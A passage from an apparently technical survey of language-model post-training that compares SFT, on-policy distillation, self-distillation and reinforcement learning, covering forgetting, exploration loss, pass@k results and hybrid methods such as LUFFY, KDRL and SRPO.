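Agrawal and colleagues also trained two students on 738 very hard mathematics problems, with the solutions as feedback. GRPO left both students unchanged, since its groups contained no successes, and SFT on the solutions lowered most of their test scores. DistIL usually scored highest. It changes both the loss and the credit assigned to earlier tokens, so these scores do not show which change helped.

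### Learning without losing earlier skills

Training on new material can damage abilities the student already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Thinking Machines Lab measured it while teaching Qwen3-8B the contents of its internal documents:

| Training | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| SFT on documents only | 43% | 45% |
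| SFT on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

In the last row, the teacher was the original Qwen3-8B and the prompts were ordinary chat requests. The student recovered most of its ability to follow instructions and kept its new knowledge. In a separate test, even SFT on a model's own answers made it worse at following instructions. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the model drifts and the training gradually becomes off-policy.

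*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), which aims to prevent the loss in the first place and needs only a set of demonstrations. The self-teacher receives the task, an expert's response and an instruction to answer in its own way. The student receives only the task and writes an attempt. Training then moves the student's token probabilities towards the self-teacher's. The derivation uses reverse KL, but forward KL worked best in practice.

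A model with an example in its prompt should be able to do the new task and still write much as it did before. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this on a tool-use test with a 7B model. It solved 42% of the tasks without demonstrations and 100% with them. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 with a demonstration in the prompt, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the demonstrations by SFT. The student therefore had to change less to reach the same skill.

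They then trained one model on three tasks in turn. With SFT, performance on each task dropped when training on the next one began, while with SDFT the model learned all three and continued to perform well on the earlier ones. But SDFT did worse than SFT with a small model. This fits the results for SDPO, since a model that makes poor use of a demonstration in its prompt can't teach itself well.

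*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. It proves, in a simplified model of reasoning, that SFT drives the probability of old correct solutions towards zero where they conflict with the new task, but keeps the others. Self-distillation can keep both kinds because it starts from solutions the student already writes.

The difference can be small in practice. Hübotter and colleagues trained students on LiveCodeBench, then tested them on four measures of other abilities. The average score fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO, 41.8 with GRPO and 41.4 with SFT on the self-teacher's correct answers. The SDPO student also learned the most.

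On-policy training does not protect earlier skills by itself. The 1.5B student in Li and colleagues' experiment trained on its own text but still lost all the gains from its earlier reinforcement learning, because its teacher never had those gains. A trainer who wants to keep a skill should check that the teacher has it.

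## Samples saved and exploration lost

The number of samples a correction saves depends on how long the student would take to find the same action by itself. If the student already takes that action on half its attempts, reinforcement learning will soon reward it and the critic adds little, but if the student takes it once in a thousand attempts, a single correction can replace a long search. Training on corrections also makes the student's other actions rarer, and one of those could be better than any action the critic would suggest.

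### Why rare success makes reinforcement learning expensive

Song and colleagues work out how the cost of reinforcement learning grows as success becomes rarer. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the share of the starting student's rollouts that succeed, and let the reward $R$ be 1 for success and 0 for failure. Pick any direction $u$ in which training could move the parameters. For a task $x$ and an output $y$, one rollout contributes

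$$Z = R\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x),\, u\big\rangle$$

to the policy gradient in that direction. Failures contribute nothing, so the averages of $Z$ and $Z^2$ both contain a factor of $\varepsilon_0$. Dividing the average of $Z$ by its root mean square gives a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\frac{|\mathbb{E}[Z]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Z^2]}} = \sqrt{\varepsilon_0}\;\frac{|\mathbb{E}[Z\mid\text{success}]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Z^2\mid\text{success}]}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\varepsilon_0}.$$

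The last step holds because an average cannot exceed the root mean square. Averaging over $N$ rollouts multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt{N}$, so it takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon_0$ rollouts to tell whether moving in direction $u$ helps or hurts. That is about 100 rollouts at a success rate of 1% and about 1,000 at 0.1%.

More rollouts may not solve the problem completely. Song and colleagues also show that successful rollouts can all point in a few similar directions. Reward alone then gives almost no information about other changes the student needs, even with an exact gradient.

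The proof assumes that every rollout comes from the starting student. In real training, the student improves, successes become more common and each further step takes fewer rollouts, so $1/\varepsilon_0$ describes how many rollouts it takes to get started. The success rate is also an average over all the training tasks. A student can learn from the easy tasks long before it solves a hard one, and some of what it learns may carry over to the hard ones.

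A correction lets the student learn a rare action without first finding it by chance. In the invoice example, the student opens `timezone.py` 0.1% of the time, so it would need about 1,000 attempts on average to do so once. One SFT step on the critic's correction raises the probability to 0.47%, which cuts the average to about 210 attempts, and five steps cut it to about two. The saving is larger when a task requires several unlikely decisions. If three decisions each have a 10% chance of being right, the student gets all three right once in 1,000 attempts on average, but a critic can supply the right decisions in three corrections.

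### Counting the critic's work

A comparison that counts only the student's rollouts leaves out the critic's computation. Song and colleagues used a Qwen3 critic with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active for each token, to comment on the attempts of an 8B student. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the active parameters, so the critic uses about 2.75 times as much per token as the student. If the critic reads an attempt and writes an analysis of the same length, it uses about as much computation as the student would on 5.5 more attempts.

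On this rough count, an attempt with feedback uses as many resources as 6.5 ordinary attempts, so it is the more efficient way to get a good action only if the student succeeds less than about 15% of the time. The threshold rises if the environment takes a lot of resources to run, because the critic can read an old log without running the task again. It falls if the critic has to read a very long rollout to correct one turn, or if several of its corrections are useless.

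The compute a critic adds per student also depends on how many students share it. Song and Zheng point out that the compute used to prepare a teacher can be divided among several students, while scoring with a larger teacher uses compute that could have trained the student for longer. They describe a study of distillation during pre-training in which, for a fixed student size and number of training tokens, better teachers helped up to a point and then made the student worse. The most useful teacher for a given compute budget may therefore be weaker than the strongest one available.

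### A better action the critic does not know

Suppose a student agent has to fix many date bugs like the one in the billing system. The critic always recommends patching the conversion function, which works for 60% of the bugs. Replacing the function with a call to a standard library would work for 90%, but the student tries this only 1% of the time. If the student learns to copy the critic, it will patch almost every time and fix about 60% of the bugs.

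Training may also make the replacement rarer. If its probability falls from 1% to 0.01% and the student patches the rest of the time, its success rate only drops from 60.3% to 60.0%. An ordinary test would not detect the change, but it makes a large difference to later reinforcement learning:

| | Replacement at 1% | Replacement at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attempts until the student first tries it | 100 | 10,000 |
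| Chance that a group of eight attempts includes it | 7.7% | 0.08% |
| Average number of attempts until the student has tried it ten times | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Training steps until the student chooses it half the time | 180 | 16,700 |

The third row matters because one success is weak evidence. Patching also succeeds more often than not, and it takes about ten tries to clearly distinguish a 90% success rate from 60%. The last row assumes the exact average policy gradient, with no sampling noise and steps of size 1 on the logits. Even then, the rarer action takes almost 100 times as long to become dominant, because the gradient on each action's logit is proportional to that action's current probability.

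Imitation does not always remove alternatives this thoroughly. If each action had its own logit, SFT on the patch would need about 5,000 steps of size 1 to reduce the replacement's probability from 1% to 0.01%, because its logit falls more slowly as it becomes rarer. If the critic had mistaken the replacement for an error and made it the rejected action in a pair, DPO would need only three steps. Real models share parameters across actions, so the speeds could be very different.

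The same problem can affect actions the teacher does know. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) argues that if a cloned student assigns very low probability to an action its demonstrator sometimes takes, later reinforcement learning may need many rollouts to observe it. A critic that gives only its preferred correction creates this risk even if it would rate several others as acceptable.

### When a student passes its teacher

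Several students in the experiments so far outperformed their teachers, although the example seems to support the common claim that imitation can never produce a student better than its teacher. LEAP's 8B student beat GPT-4o in two of three environments, helped by hidden information that GPT-4o had when it wrote the corrections but lacked in the test. SDPO's student passed its self-teacher's starting score, but that teacher was a slowly updated copy of the student, so the teacher's score was not a fixed limit.

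Training only on the teacher's successes can also raise the student's success rate above the teacher's average. Suppose a different critic recommends the replacement 20% of the time and the patch 80% of the time, for an average success rate of 66%. If the trainer keeps only the corrections that worked, the replacement makes up 27% of the remaining data, and a student that copies those proportions succeeds 68% of the time. Repeating the process would raise the figure further. The extra information comes from the tests used to filter the corrections, and filtering can't add the replacement to the data if the critic never recommends it.

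A student may also avoid its teacher's random mistakes. If a teacher makes the right choice 70% of the time and errs at random otherwise, a student that learns those probabilities and always takes the most likely action will be right every time. Taking the most likely action does not remove systematic mistakes, such as always preferring the patch.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures*, provide a more surprising case. They trained a 4B student with a 14B teacher and tested both on LiveCodeBench. Here mean@8 is the average success rate over eight attempts, and pass@8 is the share of problems solved at least once in eight:

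| Model | mean@8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4B student before training | 28.8% | 49.4% |
| 14B teacher | 46.8% | 65.2% |
| Student after SFT on the teacher's answers | 46.1% | 56.7% |
| Student after on-policy distillation | 60.9% | 67.3% |
| The same, with other attempts in the teacher's prompt | 61.9% | 67.4% |

The SFT student scored just below its teacher's average, while the students trained on their own attempts exceeded that average by at least 14 points. Yu and colleagues attribute the gain to the other attempts in the teacher's prompt, which included successes and failures on the same problem. Those attempts can explain only a small part of it, because distillation without them had already reached 60.9%. Answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, so the students may also have learned to finish within the limit, which the teacher had not been trained to do. The experiment does not separate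 these causes.

The claim therefore holds when a fixed teacher has the same information as the student and makes systematic mistakes, and outcomes are not used to choose which of its actions the student copies. The critic that proposes only the patch is such a teacher. Getting past 60% with it requires some way to try the replacement and reward it.

### Whether reinforcement learning finds new strategies

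Reinforcement learning can reward an action that no teacher knows, but only if the student tries it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this happens in practice. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

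$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $k=1$, pass@$k$ is the average success rate. With a large $k$, it shows which problems the model can solve at all. If a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99.4%. If training then raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

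Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

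Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's score when it has hundreds of attempts at a numerical answer, so the researchers read its solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could.

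Changing the algorithm made little difference. All six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared ended with a pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, recovered only part of the loss.

Distillation had the opposite effect. A 7B model trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher can add new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ones more frequent. However, DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, so some of what the student gained may have originated in reinforcement learning on a larger model.

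### Replies to the pass@k result

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k often falls at large $k$ but dispute what this implies. If $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, a small increase in $p$ raises pass@k by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times that increase. At large $k$, that factor is almost zero unless $p$ is tiny. If one attempt in eight succeeds, pass@256 is already practically 100%, so further training on that problem can barely improve it. That training can still concentrate the student on a few solutions and make it lose solutions to other problems.

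Most of the training budget goes to problems the model already solves reliably. When Chen and colleagues trained a 7B model for 20 epochs, the share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between epochs 5 and 20, its average pass@1 on two mathematics benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping at epoch 5 would have avoided most of the loss in pass@256 and lowered final pass@1 by only 0.4 percentage points.

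They then tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but more problems that had been solvable no longer were, so the total fell. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight of the current model's attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from those problems. Chen and colleagues gave every failed attempt a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average, so each update made the sampled failures less likely. They turned this into a method that weights each problem by how much it could still add to pass@k:

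| Training | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 78.5% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| Policy gradient with ±1 rewards | not compared here | 68.7% | 10.4% | 50.0% |
| Weighted by possible gain | 37.1% | 78.5% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The weighted method kept the base model's pass@256 on OlympiadBench, while GRPO reached a higher pass@1 of 39.6%. The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 is three problems out of 30.

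This is good evidence that reinforcement learning need not shrink the set of solvable problems, but weaker evidence that it creates new abilities. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solvable problems. Penalising failures also shifts probability only towards answers the student might already have written.

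Other studies disagree on whether training can expand the set of problems a model can solve. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning changed a model's output distribution but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors, which favours Yue and colleagues' view. But Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, cite ProRL (2025), where prolonged training under a KL constraint did expand the set. The constraint alone is unlikely to explain this, because when Yue and colleagues added a small KL penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell sharply.

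*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a mechanism close to the date-bug example. In a simplified model with two kinds of solution, reinforcement learning can settle on the wrong kind before sampling any of the rare correct ones. This should mainly hurt performance on problems that the base model solves only occasionally. So even without a critic, a student can lose a better action if training samples too little before it settles.

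Yue and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, which mostly wrote a single answer without acting in an environment. They suggest that better exploration and interaction over many turns might produce new strategies. Their result is a reason to check whether a particular training run has narrowed the student, but it does not establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can discover in larger models.

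### Success on average and variety across attempts

Imitation can also leave a student with less variety than its teacher. In Yu and colleagues' results, SFT on the teacher's answers brought the student within a point of the teacher's mean@8 but left it 8.5 points behind on pass@8. The student succeeded about as often as its teacher, but on a smaller range of problems. It still solved more problems than before training, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation widens coverage.

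Feedback can also raise one measure while lowering the other. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues trained an 8B student with a self-teacher and varied which of the student's other attempts went into the teacher's prompt:

| Attempts in the self-teacher's prompt | LiveCodeBench, mean@8 | LiveCodeBench, pass@8 | Chemistry, mean@8 | Chemistry, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success | 49.5% | 64.3% | 51.9% | 58.9% |
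| One success and one failure | 58.9% | 62.0% | 60.5% | 68.1% |
| Two successes | 55.6% | 64.0% | 52.6% | 59.0% |
| Two successes and one failure | 61.8% | 67.2% | 74.3% | 83.5% |

Adding a failure to one success raised mean@8 on LiveCodeBench by 9.4 points and lowered pass@8 by 2.3, or only about three of the 131 problems. The failure may have steered the student away from a whole family of approaches, a few of which would have worked. But both measures rose on the chemistry questions, and they also rose on LiveCodeBench when the failure accompanied two successes. With two successes and a failure, each of the student's programs also used a more varied vocabulary than an SDPO student's, and the programs differed more from one another in structure. These results give little reason to leave failures out, though they show why a trainer should look at both measures.

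Even together, both measures may not predict what will happen in later training. Zhang and colleagues studied this in command-line agents. They compared standard SFT, which masks the environment's output from the loss, with a version they call ActObs, which also trains the student to predict the terminal's output. The student never has to generate that output in use, but it must learn what each command does in order to predict it.

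They fine-tuned Qwen3 students on 50,000 rollouts from DeepSeek-V3.2, then gave each the same GRPO training on 2,392 other tasks. The test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 89 tasks and 16 attempts at each. The 8B students scored as follows:

| SFT loss | After SFT, pass@1 | After SFT, pass@16 | After GRPO, pass@1 | After GRPO, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 9.2% | 24.7% | 12.3% | 23.6% |
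| Actions and terminal output (ActObs) | 7.9% | 22.5% | 11.0% | 27.0% |

After SFT, the action-only student was slightly ahead on both measures. During GRPO, the number of tasks it could solve fell from 22 to 21, while the ActObs student's rose from 20 to 24. After GRPO, the ActObs student solved three tasks that the action-only student could not, and that no student had solved before GRPO. With 4B students, ActObs led on both measures after GRPO, with 7.2% against 5.6% at one attempt and 19.1% against 18.0% at 16 attempts.

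These differences amount to only a few tasks. The reported standard errors, about 1.2 points at pass@16, cover variation between attempts but not between training runs. Varying the weight on the terminal output gives more consistent evidence. As the weight increased, the 8B student's pass@8 after GRPO rose steadily and its pass@1 fell.

Zhang and colleagues attributed the difference to which choices the student might still make. After GRPO, both students had about the same uncertainty over how a command should begin, but the ActObs student had more uncertainty over later parts, such as options and file paths. In one task it varied the launch settings of a virtual machine one by one until it found a memory setting that worked. Making the action-only student's choices more random did not close the gap. Another method produced a student with even more random choices but a lower pass@16, so it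 matters which alternatives keep some probability.

Methods such as LEAP write a corrected action without carrying it out, so the student has no resulting observation to predict. Methods that let the teacher act during the rollout do record that observation, and could train the student to predict it. Zhang and colleagues tested complete teacher rollouts, so whether the benefit extends to corrected ones is an open question.

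### Saving samples by exploring better

Models can also learn from less feedback without corrections. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9B Gemma model only on choices between pairs of answers. Their method used fewer than 20,000 choices to match ordinary offline training on 200,000.

The offline version collects all its choices between answers from the starting model, fits a reward model to them and then trains the student. The more efficient version updates both models after every batch of 64 prompts, so each new comparison is between answers the current student might give. It also estimates the reward model's uncertainty from disagreement among several prediction heads. It uses this estimate to help select which two answers to compare, because a choice is more informative when the reward model cannot already predict it.

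Training online in this way tends to improve the student for a while and then make it collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the reinforcement signal for every answer:

$$\text{signal} = P(\text{answer beats the other}) - \tfrac12 + \epsilon.$$

The signals for the two answers in a pair would cancel out exactly without the constant, so adding the constant gives the student a slight overall push towards the answers it has just written.

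The tenfold saving combines all these changes, so it does not measure the value of exploration alone. A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, simulated the human choices and also judged the final answers. The often-quoted 1,000-fold saving at one million choices is an extrapolation. The online procedure also uses extra computation to save labels, generating 32 answers for every choice it requests. This is worthwhile when a person has to make the choice, but less clearly so when a cheap model can.

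The experiment still shows that the fair baseline for judging the savings from corrections is a reinforcement learning method with good exploration. A critic that cuts the required feedback tenfold compared with offline training may have no advantage over a method that chooses its comparisons well. However, such a method can select only from answers the student writes. Asghari and colleagues draw 16 answers per prompt before choosing a pair. An action with a probability of 1% appears among 16 samples about 15% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.01% appears about 0.16% of the time.

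## Combining corrections with reinforcement learning

Many training methods combine corrections with rewards because a correction can show the student an action it would almost never try, and a reward can show whether that action works. These methods differ mainly in when they introduce corrections and which attempts they correct. These choices determine how much the student can still explore.

### Corrections before reinforcement learning

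The simplest design starts with SFT on corrections or full teacher solutions. This makes the teacher's actions likely enough for the student to sample, and reinforcement learning then rewards the ones that work. The student explores freely during reinforcement learning, but it will rarely try an action that SFT made very unlikely.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, compared this design with several others. They trained a 7B Qwen2.5-Math student on mathematics problems, using solutions by DeepSeek-R1 that reached the right answer. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on three tests of other subjects:

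| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 | |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5 | 57.3 | not listed |
| SFT alone | 44.1 | 47.5 | 192 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 | 1,040 |
| Reinforcement learning with an added SFT loss | 40.1 | 46.0 | 1,064 |
| Teacher solutions inside the GRPO group (LUFFY) | 50.1 | 57.8 | 616 |

Running SFT before reinforcement learning raised the mathematics score by 2.7 points but lowered the score in other subjects by 12.5 points, compared with reinforcement learning alone. SFT alone also scored poorly in other subjects, so the weakness was probably there before reinforcement learning began. Adding an SFT loss throughout reinforcement learning gave the lowest mathematics score of any trained student. Both combinations took a long time to train because SFT made the student's answers excessively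 long.

The student that scores best after the first stage is not always the best one to train further with reinforcement learning. *RL Starts before RL*, a study described by Song and Zheng, prepared students by distillation on text they had generated themselves. Students trained with reverse KL scored better before reinforcement learning, but those trained with forward KL scored better afterwards on 14 of 20 tasks. Forward KL preserves more of the teacher's options, which would explain the reversal, but Song and Zheng caution that the study's measurements do not establish this. A trainer choosing a first stage should therefore test each candidate with a short run of reinforcement learning.

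If the first stage has made the student too predictable, the trainer can try to restore some variety to its outputs. *Policy Reheater*, also in Song and Zheng's survey, trains the student on a softened version of its own predictions before reinforcement learning resumes. This helped students whose outputs had very little variety left, but it can destabilise students whose outputs already vary a lot.

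### Alternating scores and corrections

An early method alternated between the two signals. In *ARES* (Byun, Chun and colleagues, 2024), small student models with 251 and 790 million parameters answered questions about text and images, writing out their reasoning first. The teacher, Claude 3 Haiku, scored each sentence of the reasoning from 0 to 1. The researchers subtracted 0.5 from each score and used the results as rewards in PPO. After this training, the student wrote out its reasoning again, and the teacher corrected it only where needed. The student then trained on the corrected reasoning by SFT, and the cycle repeated.

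If the student broke off a useful sentence halfway, a low score made the whole sentence less likely, including the useful part, whereas a correction completed it. During the scoring stage, the student developed habits of its own, such as explaining why the other answer options were wrong. The corrections could preserve these habits because they started from the student's own text. When the teacher corrected a student that had skipped the scoring stage, the resulting explanations contained less information.

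On the ScienceQA benchmark, the smaller student model's accuracy rose from 85.95% to 86.70% after the first scoring stage and to 87.81% after the first corrections. A second round of scoring and corrections raised it to 87.88% and then 88.38%. Corrections accounted for about two thirds of the total gain. This share is approximate because Byun and colleagues also replaced the separate model that turned the reasoning into an answer, which may have affected the first step. Corrections were of limited use when the reinforcement learning settings were too aggressive, because the student then produced strange words or nothing at all, and the teacher's corrections stopped making sense.

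### An added loss with a fading weight

Instead of taking turns, the two signals can act in the same update. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *KDRL*, add on-policy distillation to GRPO. The student writes all the attempts, a checker rewards them, and a teacher grades their tokens. The objective is

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12 R_t^2\Big], \qquad R_t = \log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

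The squared term looks unfamiliar, but its gradient is the one from on-policy distillation. For token $t$ of attempt $i$, the whole update moves the parameters along

$$\big(A_i + \beta R_t\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t).$$

Training adds the teacher's grade $R_t$, multiplied by $\beta$, to the advantage. In the invoice example, the student writes `format` and the teacher's grade is −3.56. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the advantage of this failed attempt is −0.38. With $\beta = 0.002$, the teacher's grade adds only −0.007. But the advantages in a group sum to zero, so they largely cancel on tokens that every attempt contains, while the teacher's grades can add up. If all eight attempts fail, their advantages are all zero and only the teacher's grades remain.

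In the fading version, $\beta$ starts at 0.005 and falls by 0.00005 per step until it reaches 0.001 at step 80 of 280. It then stays constant, so the teacher's influence weakens but does not disappear.

Xu and colleagues trained two students, each with a 7B teacher that had itself gone through reinforcement learning. The 1.5B student had already learned from a larger model's reasoning, while the 3B student was a base model. Averages over six mathematics benchmarks were:

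| Training | 1.5B student | 3B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 21.3 |
| SFT on the teacher's solutions | 51.5 | not run |
| GRPO | 54.6 | 31.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 56.1 | 30.8 |
| Both, with fixed $\beta$ | 56.8 | not run |
| Both, with fading $\beta$ | 57.2 | 32.5 |

The combination did best for both students, but it beat the better single method by only 1.1 and 1.2 points. Fading the weight added only 0.4 points over keeping it fixed. The result also held when training time was equal. On the 1.5B student, about 80 hours allowed 460 steps of GRPO but only 200 of distillation.

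The 3B student's training curves show why it helps to keep the reward. Distillation raised the reward faster than GRPO at first, but it soon levelled off and GRPO overtook it. The combination stayed ahead of both. With the combination, the student can still discover and be rewarded for an action the teacher is unlikely to choose, although the teacher's term discourages it.

How the signals are combined matters more than the schedule. In another version, Xu and colleagues summed the teacher's terms over the whole answer and added the sum to the reward before GRPO calculated its advantages. Training collapsed early, probably because the answers were long. If the teacher's term averages −0.1 per token over 10,000 tokens, even a $\beta$ of 0.002 subtracts 2 from a reward that is at most 1, so the score mostly reflects length and style.

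### Teacher solutions inside the GRPO group

LUFFY, Yan and colleagues' method, treats the teacher's solution as one more attempt. Each group contains seven attempts by the student and one correct solution by the teacher, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's average. If the student fails all seven times, the teacher's solution gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If the student succeeds three times, its successes and the teacher's solution all get +0.5. If it succeeds every time, all the advantages are zero. The teacher's influence on each problem therefore fades as the student gets better at that problem, without a schedule.

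The teacher's solution did not come from the student, so the usual policy gradient needs an importance weight, which is a token's probability under the student divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Yan and colleagues set the denominator to 1 so that they can use existing solutions without knowing the teacher's probabilities. The weight is then the student's probability for the token, so the student learns almost nothing from the steps least familiar to it.

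In practice, this version improved quickly and then levelled off at about the score of ordinary reinforcement learning. The student was reinforcing the parts of the solutions it already found likely, and its choices became predictable even faster than without a teacher. Yan and colleagues therefore pass the weight $p$ through the function $f(p) = p/(p+0.1)$. The factor on each token's gradient changes from $p$ to $0.1p/(p+0.1)^2$:

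| Student's probability for the teacher's token | SFT | Plain importance weight | Reshaped weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The new weight shifts learning from familiar tokens to those to which the student assigns a probability of around 10%. A token at 0.1%, such as `timezone` in the invoice example, gets ten times its plain weight but a hundredth of its SFT weight. LUFFY should therefore be slower than SFT at teaching a single action the student almost never takes, but it disturbs the student less.

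LUFFY scored 4.6 points higher in mathematics than reinforcement learning alone, and about the same in other subjects. The often-quoted gain of 6.4 points compares it with earlier published models, which were trained on different data. The benefit was clearest when training Llama-3.1-8B on a set of hard problems, where the training reward fell to zero with ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily with LUFFY.

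The student's choices also stayed more varied throughout training, whereas with ordinary reinforcement learning they became almost fully predictable after about 200 steps. This is encouraging but weak evidence about exploration. Zhang and colleagues found with command-line agents that choosing more randomly does not necessarily solve more tasks.

### Partial solutions that the student completes

A teacher can also supply only the start of a solution. Jiang and colleagues describe several such methods. BREAD starts the student's rollouts from points along an expert's solution. In prefix sampling, the student continues from the opening of a correct solution, and the trainer applies an SFT loss to the opening and a reinforcement learning loss to the continuation. UFT takes the first steps from expert data, and the student generates the rest.

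Suppose a task has three decisions, and the student gets each one right 10% of the time. Alone, it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and only 0.8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If the expert makes the first two decisions, the student succeeds 10% of the time and 57% of groups contain a success. Once the student gets the last decision right 90% of the time, the trainer can give it the second decision as well, and 53% of groups will still contain a success. When it has learned that one equally well, 49% of groups contain a success without any help. The student learns the decisions one at a time instead of having to get all three right by luck.

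The SFT loss on the opening matters because the student must eventually write that part itself. Without this loss, it could become very good at finishing solutions without learning how to start them.

With this design, the student can explore only what comes after the opening. In the date-bug example, if the expert's part ends with a half-written patch to the conversion function, the student will probably never try replacing the function. Starting some attempts from the beginning of the task avoids this. The opening can also consist of the student's own steps up to its mistake, followed by the corrected action, after which the student continues.

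Jiang and colleagues report that UFT has exponentially better sample efficiency, as the example would suggest for longer chains of decisions. They also report that BREAD needs fewer demonstrations and trains more stably. However, their survey includes no scores for these methods, so we cannot tell from it whether partial solutions work better than LUFFY's complete ones.

### Corrections only for failed attempts

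A successful attempt may not need correcting. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing*, apply this idea to SDPO, in which a self-teacher rereads the student's attempt with extra information. They found that SDPO improved faster than GRPO at first, then fell behind and often collapsed.

One cause was that SDPO trained the student to make each correct answer more like a different correct answer from the same group, which was included in the self-teacher's prompt. When Li and colleagues applied SDPO only to correct attempts, performance dropped and training became unstable. Applying it only to failed attempts preserved most of the benefit.

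Sample-Routed Policy Optimization (SRPO) sends each failed attempt to SDPO if the group contains a correct answer to learn from. All other attempts go to GRPO. Each method is weighted by its number of tokens, so GRPO's share grows as the student improves. In a group with both correct and failed attempts, only the correct ones go to GRPO, and they have positive advantages. The reward therefore only reinforces correct attempts, and the self-teacher determines how to change the failed ones.

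The self-teacher's predictions also become less certain as training goes on. SRPO gives uncertain predictions less weight by multiplying each token's weight by $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the self-teacher's distribution, a measure of its uncertainty. A token with an entropy of 1 counts 37% as much as one the self-teacher is sure about.

The tests covered four sciences and tool use. For an 8B student, the table gives the average of the best scores reached within each training time:

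| Training | 1 hour | 5 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.8 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| SDPO | 64.8 | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| Both signals on every attempt | 67.2 | 72.3 | 72.3 |
| SRPO without the uncertainty weights | 66.5 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| SRPO | 66.9 | 75.5 | 77.4 |

Using both signals on every attempt worked best for the first hour and then stopped helping. Separating them by outcome scored 0.7 points lower early on but 3.3 points higher by the tenth hour. The table lists each method's best score so far, so later declines, including SDPO's collapse, don't appear in it.

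SRPO lets the student keep different correct solutions because nothing forces them to resemble one another. But it cannot help when every attempt in a group fails, because these experiments used only the student's own successes as extra information. Error messages or an outside critic could provide information in those cases.

Xu and colleagues found something similar with KDRL. Dropping the teacher's term for correct answers left accuracy about the same and shortened the answers by more than 10%. Keeping the term only for groups in which every attempt failed helped much less, so failed attempts evidently also benefit from a teacher when their group contains correct answers.

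### Training the first answer on its revision

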